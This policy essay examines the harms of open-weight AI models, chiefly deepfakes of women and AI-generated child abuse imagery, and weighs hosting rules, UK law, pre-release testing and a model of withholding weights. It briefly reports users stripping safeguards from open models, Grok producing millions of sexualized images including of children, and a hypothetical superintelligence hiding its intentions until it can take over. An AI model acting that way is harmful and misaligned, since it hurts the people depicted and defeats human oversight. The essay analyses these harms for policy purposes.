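At one byte per weight, a copy of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, about as much as 700,000 songs. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could download it in under three days. Running it is harder. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together, so most people who can download the model can't run it. But the smaller of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

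Image models are even smaller, and people adapt them by training an add-on file that teaches the model one new subject, such as a particular person's face. These files are small and work offline, so they are hard to remove from circulation.

| | Song | Gun design | Add-on for an image model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a user needs | A phone | A printer, other parts and often weeks of work | A home computer with a good graphics card | At least 64 AI chips |
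| Where people get it | Each other's computers and many websites | About 2,100 places online in 2023 | Mostly two large sites, plus private forums | Sites that can send terabytes |

A copied song stays the same song, but anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it. People can also remove an open model's safeguards, and Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without them, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

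Governments therefore have a way to restrict the use of the largest open models that they never had with songs. A government could find most of the data centers able to run Kimi K3, even though it couldn't delete every copy of the model. This wouldn't work for image models, which run on home computers and have caused the best-documented harm.

### Deepfakes of women

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how easy it is to get models that make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of identifiable people. They collected the names, descriptions, tags and download counts of models on Civitai and Hugging Face, two of the largest sites for sharing open models. For ethical reasons, they didn't generate any images.

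On Civitai, 34,439 models had the tag "Celebrity", which almost always meant that the model made realistic images of a real person. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers then examined 15,349 versions of two popular open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from both sites. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of whom were women. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models on Civitai, 97 depicted women and one a man.

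The subjects didn't have to be famous. More than 1,000 of the celebrity models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers. Some creators said they needed only about 20 pictures to train a model, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes.

Download counts don't measure how many people were harmed. Some users will have made nothing or a harmless portrait, while others may have made thousands of sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit one, but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The study is much better evidence of who the targets were than of how much abuse there was.

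### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, looks for images of child sexual abuse online and works to get them removed. Its analysts judged 6,310 AI-generated images to be illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

The increase looks less steep over a longer period, because 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, up 14% on 2024. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images, since analysts found only 13 videos that year. In 2025 still images fell by about a third, to 4,586, while videos rose to 3,443. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the number of still images in 2026 will be about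 80% higher than in 2024.

These numbers also depend on where the analysts look, and they miss whatever offenders share privately. AI images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images in 2025, and the most common age group that year was seven to ten. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, girls appeared in 98% of the images where analysts recorded age and sex.

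Fake sexual images can harm the people they depict. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes offenders adapting models to depict survivors of earlier abuse, including a woman now in her twenties whose abuse ended when she was eight. Other victims are children whose classmates have faked pictures of them. British children can use Report Remove to request the removal of sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports involving images that the child believed were fake, up from 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Children have been able to mark an image as fake only since 2025, so part of the increase may come from more children using this option.

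Some of the offenders are children too. In a Spanish case in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 said they were victims of apps that make a clothed person look naked, and 11 boys had made or shared the pictures. A much larger wave of sexual deepfakes in South Korea in 2024 affected more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, and more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

The harm falls mostly on women and girls, but the offenders range from organized abusers to schoolboys with no technical skill. A remedy aimed at one kind of offender may not reach another.

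### Would it have happened without open models?

The best evidence that openness matters comes from offenders' choice of tools. The IWF reports that open models are still the "tool of choice" for people who make abuse images of children. Some of their forums warn members against AI services that run on a company's computers, or ban people who use them, because the company could identify the user.

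Closed models can also do enormous damage if their owners are careless. In late December 2025, Grok, the AI system run by Elon Musk's xAI on the social network X, gained one-click picture editing. CCDH's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. CCDH is a campaign group, and its figures aren't comparable with IWF's because "sexualized" is a broader term than the legal standard IWF applies. But xAI could change the feature for everyone at once, and nobody can do that to the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers.

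The marginal risk of open image models therefore differs between groups. Offenders who refuse to use a company's service would have had few good substitutes, so open models probably added a lot to what they could do. The effect is harder to judge for a schoolboy who uses an app, because the app's owner might have found a closed model to run instead.

Stable Diffusion has been available since 2022, so the effect of each later release has to be assessed separately, by what the new model can do that older ones couldn't. That effect can still be large. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44% of the new Flux add-ons there depicted identifiable people. The timing is evidence that one more open model can make a difference, though it doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump.

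There is much less evidence that open models in particular are to blame for hacking and terrorism. The best-known AI intrusion of 2026, at Hugging Face, came from an internal OpenAI model. In October, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) still treated a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a future event.

The known cases are probably a biased sample, though. The developer of a closed model can check its logs and report what a customer did, but nobody keeps such a log for a model on a private machine. If equal numbers of criminals used open and closed models, we would hear more about the ones using closed models.

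### Hosting sites and payments

Hosting sites look like a good place to control released models because two of them carry so many. In the Stable Diffusion sample, Hawkins and colleagues found 799 deepfake models on Civitai and 11 on Hugging Face. Hugging Face banned content that depicts people without their consent. Civitai's rules covered the pictures shown on the site, so a model of a real woman could stay up as long as its sample images weren't suggestive.

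Civitai did better with rules it enforced. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images, and the researchers found no models there for making realistic images of children. But IWF's analysts found 202 such models on a single dark-web forum in December 2025. The ban probably kept them away from casual users but, much like the blocking of The Pirate Bay, it didn't stop people who already knew where to look.

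The celebrity models came from a small group of Civitai users. Of the 2,804 who had uploaded at least one, 1,397 had uploaded exactly one, and the other 1,407 accounted for 96% of the models. One user had posted 975. Banning these 1,407 accounts would have stopped most new uploads for a while without affecting people who used Civitai for other things. Some of the banned users would have come back under new names, and the ban would not have undone the 15 million downloads.

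Payment companies are another possible point of control, since most online businesses need to accept cards. They have little influence over the uploaders, who had earned a total of about $1,500 in tips, paid in a currency that Civitai sells to its users. A card company could put much more pressure on Civitai, and on the subscription services that IWF found selling access to models of particular children. But some people who sell abuse images accept only cryptocurrency.

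Some British rules apply to the images rather than the models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives online platforms 48 hours after a valid report to remove intimate images posted without consent, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). This helps a victim who finds the picture, but it doesn't stop the model from making another.

### Making the model itself a crime

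The same Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator for child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years, and the offense applies throughout the United Kingdom, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offense covers a "thing" made or adapted for that use, according to *Online Safety*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion doesn't fit that description, although someone could adapt it so that it does.

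The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a related offense of making or supplying tools that fake intimate images of people.

A ban on possession makes more sense for AI models adapted to make abuse images of children than for gun files. Most people who download a gun design probably never make the gun, but hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own such a model, and the Act has defenses for people investigating crime.

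The ban can also work without erasing the files. British police and their partners arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse of all kinds, so they are already searching many of the computers that might hold such a model.

It is too early to know whether this is working. According to Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), the Act was due to take effect on June 29, 2026, one day before the end of the period covered by IWF's latest count.

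In March 2026 the European Union was still negotiating a similar offense, and US federal law had no offense aimed at the generators. American prosecutors can charge people who make the images, but one federal court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated ones.

### Testing before release

A developer has full control of a model only until it releases the weights, so it has to test the model before then. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it deliberately retrained the model to do harmful things and measured how dangerous it became, which is the right kind of test for a model that anyone can retrain. OpenAI concluded that the danger wasn't "substantially" greater than that of existing models, and released the model.

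Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI set its own standard and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. The baseline for OpenAI's comparison also rises with each release. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users.

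Testing models for child abuse images has an extra difficulty because making such an image is a crime, even for a tester. The British government has moved to let approved bodies, possibly including the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), test models legally. But companies have no legal duty to test their models before release. The IWF wants testing to be mandatory, and in a poll it commissioned, 78% of British adults agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing a model.

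### Whom does withholding delay?

A developer that doesn't like the test results can withhold the weights. Commey's paper uses a mathematical model to work out whom this restrains.

A developer can keep a model behind its own service, give it to selected defenders and publish it later, publish it now with safeguards, or publish it now with almost none. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for other ways to get a similar ability, like using a foreign rival's model or stealing the weights. Defenders can also look for alternatives, though often more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

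If the developer withholds the model, each sophisticated attacker or defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute, finding one at a constant rate of λ a year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, values chosen for illustration rather than measured.

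| Group | Average wait if the model is withheld | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What publishing adds to that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. In that case, publishing a model that is equally useful to both helps defenders more. But this reverses easily, since at these rates a model 30% more useful for attack than for defense would help attackers slightly more after a year.

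Publishing helps opportunistic attackers the most, which is why Commey says the result about delay isn't enough to decide whether to publish. He compares the four choices by adding up the benefits and harms of each over time, including a one-time penalty because nobody can recall published weights.

With his main values, the best choice is to give the model to defenders for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second, followed by keeping the model closed and, last, publishing with almost no safeguards. When he tried 2,048 combinations of values, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6%, defenders first in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations he tried, not probabilities. When he allowed a wider range of values, closed access was best 32.3% of the time,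 almost as often as publishing with safeguards.

The amount of opportunistic misuse affects whether closed access is best more than the speed of sophisticated attackers does. Closed access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. It was best in 25.3% of the combinations with the slowest sophisticated attackers and 12.9% of those with the fastest.

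The assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, matter just as much. Commey values them at 0.34 a year for publishing with safeguards and 0.08 for closed access. After discounting, the difference adds up to about 0.74, more than twice publishing's lead over closed access in his main example. Without those extra benefits, closed access would rank above immediate publication. So a reader who thinks the benefits are exaggerated has no reason to accept the ranking.

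The least realistic assumption is that everyone finds substitutes independently. Commey acknowledges that this excludes events that affect everyone at once. But the most likely substitute for a withheld model is a rival's open model, which is usually released within four to seven months and reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. In that case, withholding delays both groups about equally, and the advantage to sophisticated attackers mostly disappears.

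Commey's model is more useful for judging a head start for defenders. A head start works only if defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. In the main example, defenders take about five months on average to set up that protection. They have a 72% chance of finishing in time with a head start of 1.72 years, but about 9% with two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3.

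The case for withholding a model looks much stronger for image generators than for models that find software flaws. A woman can't protect herself from a deepfake by running the same model, so defenders gain almost nothing from its release. Many of the people who misuse image generators are opportunists, whom release helps most. It is years too late to withhold Stable Diffusion and Flux, which are already public.

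### Waiting for a first incident

Scott Alexander accepts that people will misuse open models but doesn't think it's worth fighting for a ban in advance. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster and then overreacts after one happens, as it did after the September 11 attacks. He thinks early campaigns use up goodwill and usually fail, so he would save them for dangers where the first incident would come too late to be a warning.

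His example of such a danger is a superintelligent AI that wants to take over, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking is different because governments will act long before the internet collapses if open models lead to billions of dollars in damage. And if defenders cope better than he expects, waiting will have avoided an unnecessary ban on something useful.

He finds biological attacks scarier, but applies similar reasoning. Most past attackers were incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He argues that AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. Someone would kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

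Alexander states the main objection himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold stage. If a year separates the two stages and somebody attempts an AI-assisted attack every two years on average, there is a 61% chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. With two attempts a year, the chance of no warning drops to 14%, which is still high if the next attack could kill millions.

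The deadliness of attacks may not rise gradually either. Alexander's examples, such as anthrax, don't spread from person to person, so the number of deaths depends largely on how much the attacker can make and distribute. An attack with a contagious disease may infect nobody if it fails and start an epidemic if it succeeds.

The authorities would also have to realize that the first attack was a warning. If the attacker ran an open model at home, investigators might never learn that AI had helped.

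Abuse images partly test Alexander's theory, because the harm has already happened. Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, and by 2023 people were using image models to make abuse images of children. Britain's new offenses became law in April 2026, but they do not cover general-purpose image models. South Korea responded faster, but by making it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes. Neither country banned open image models. A deadly attack would probably frighten governments more than the abuse of women and girls has, but governments may not react as quickly or as broadly as he expects.

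Even a quick ban would stop only later releases. That would be enough if the model used in the first attack were the most dangerous one available. But if a developer had already published the weights of a far more dangerous model, a ban couldn't recall them. Governments would then have to rely on restricting the chips needed to run that model and the laboratory supplies needed to follow its instructions.
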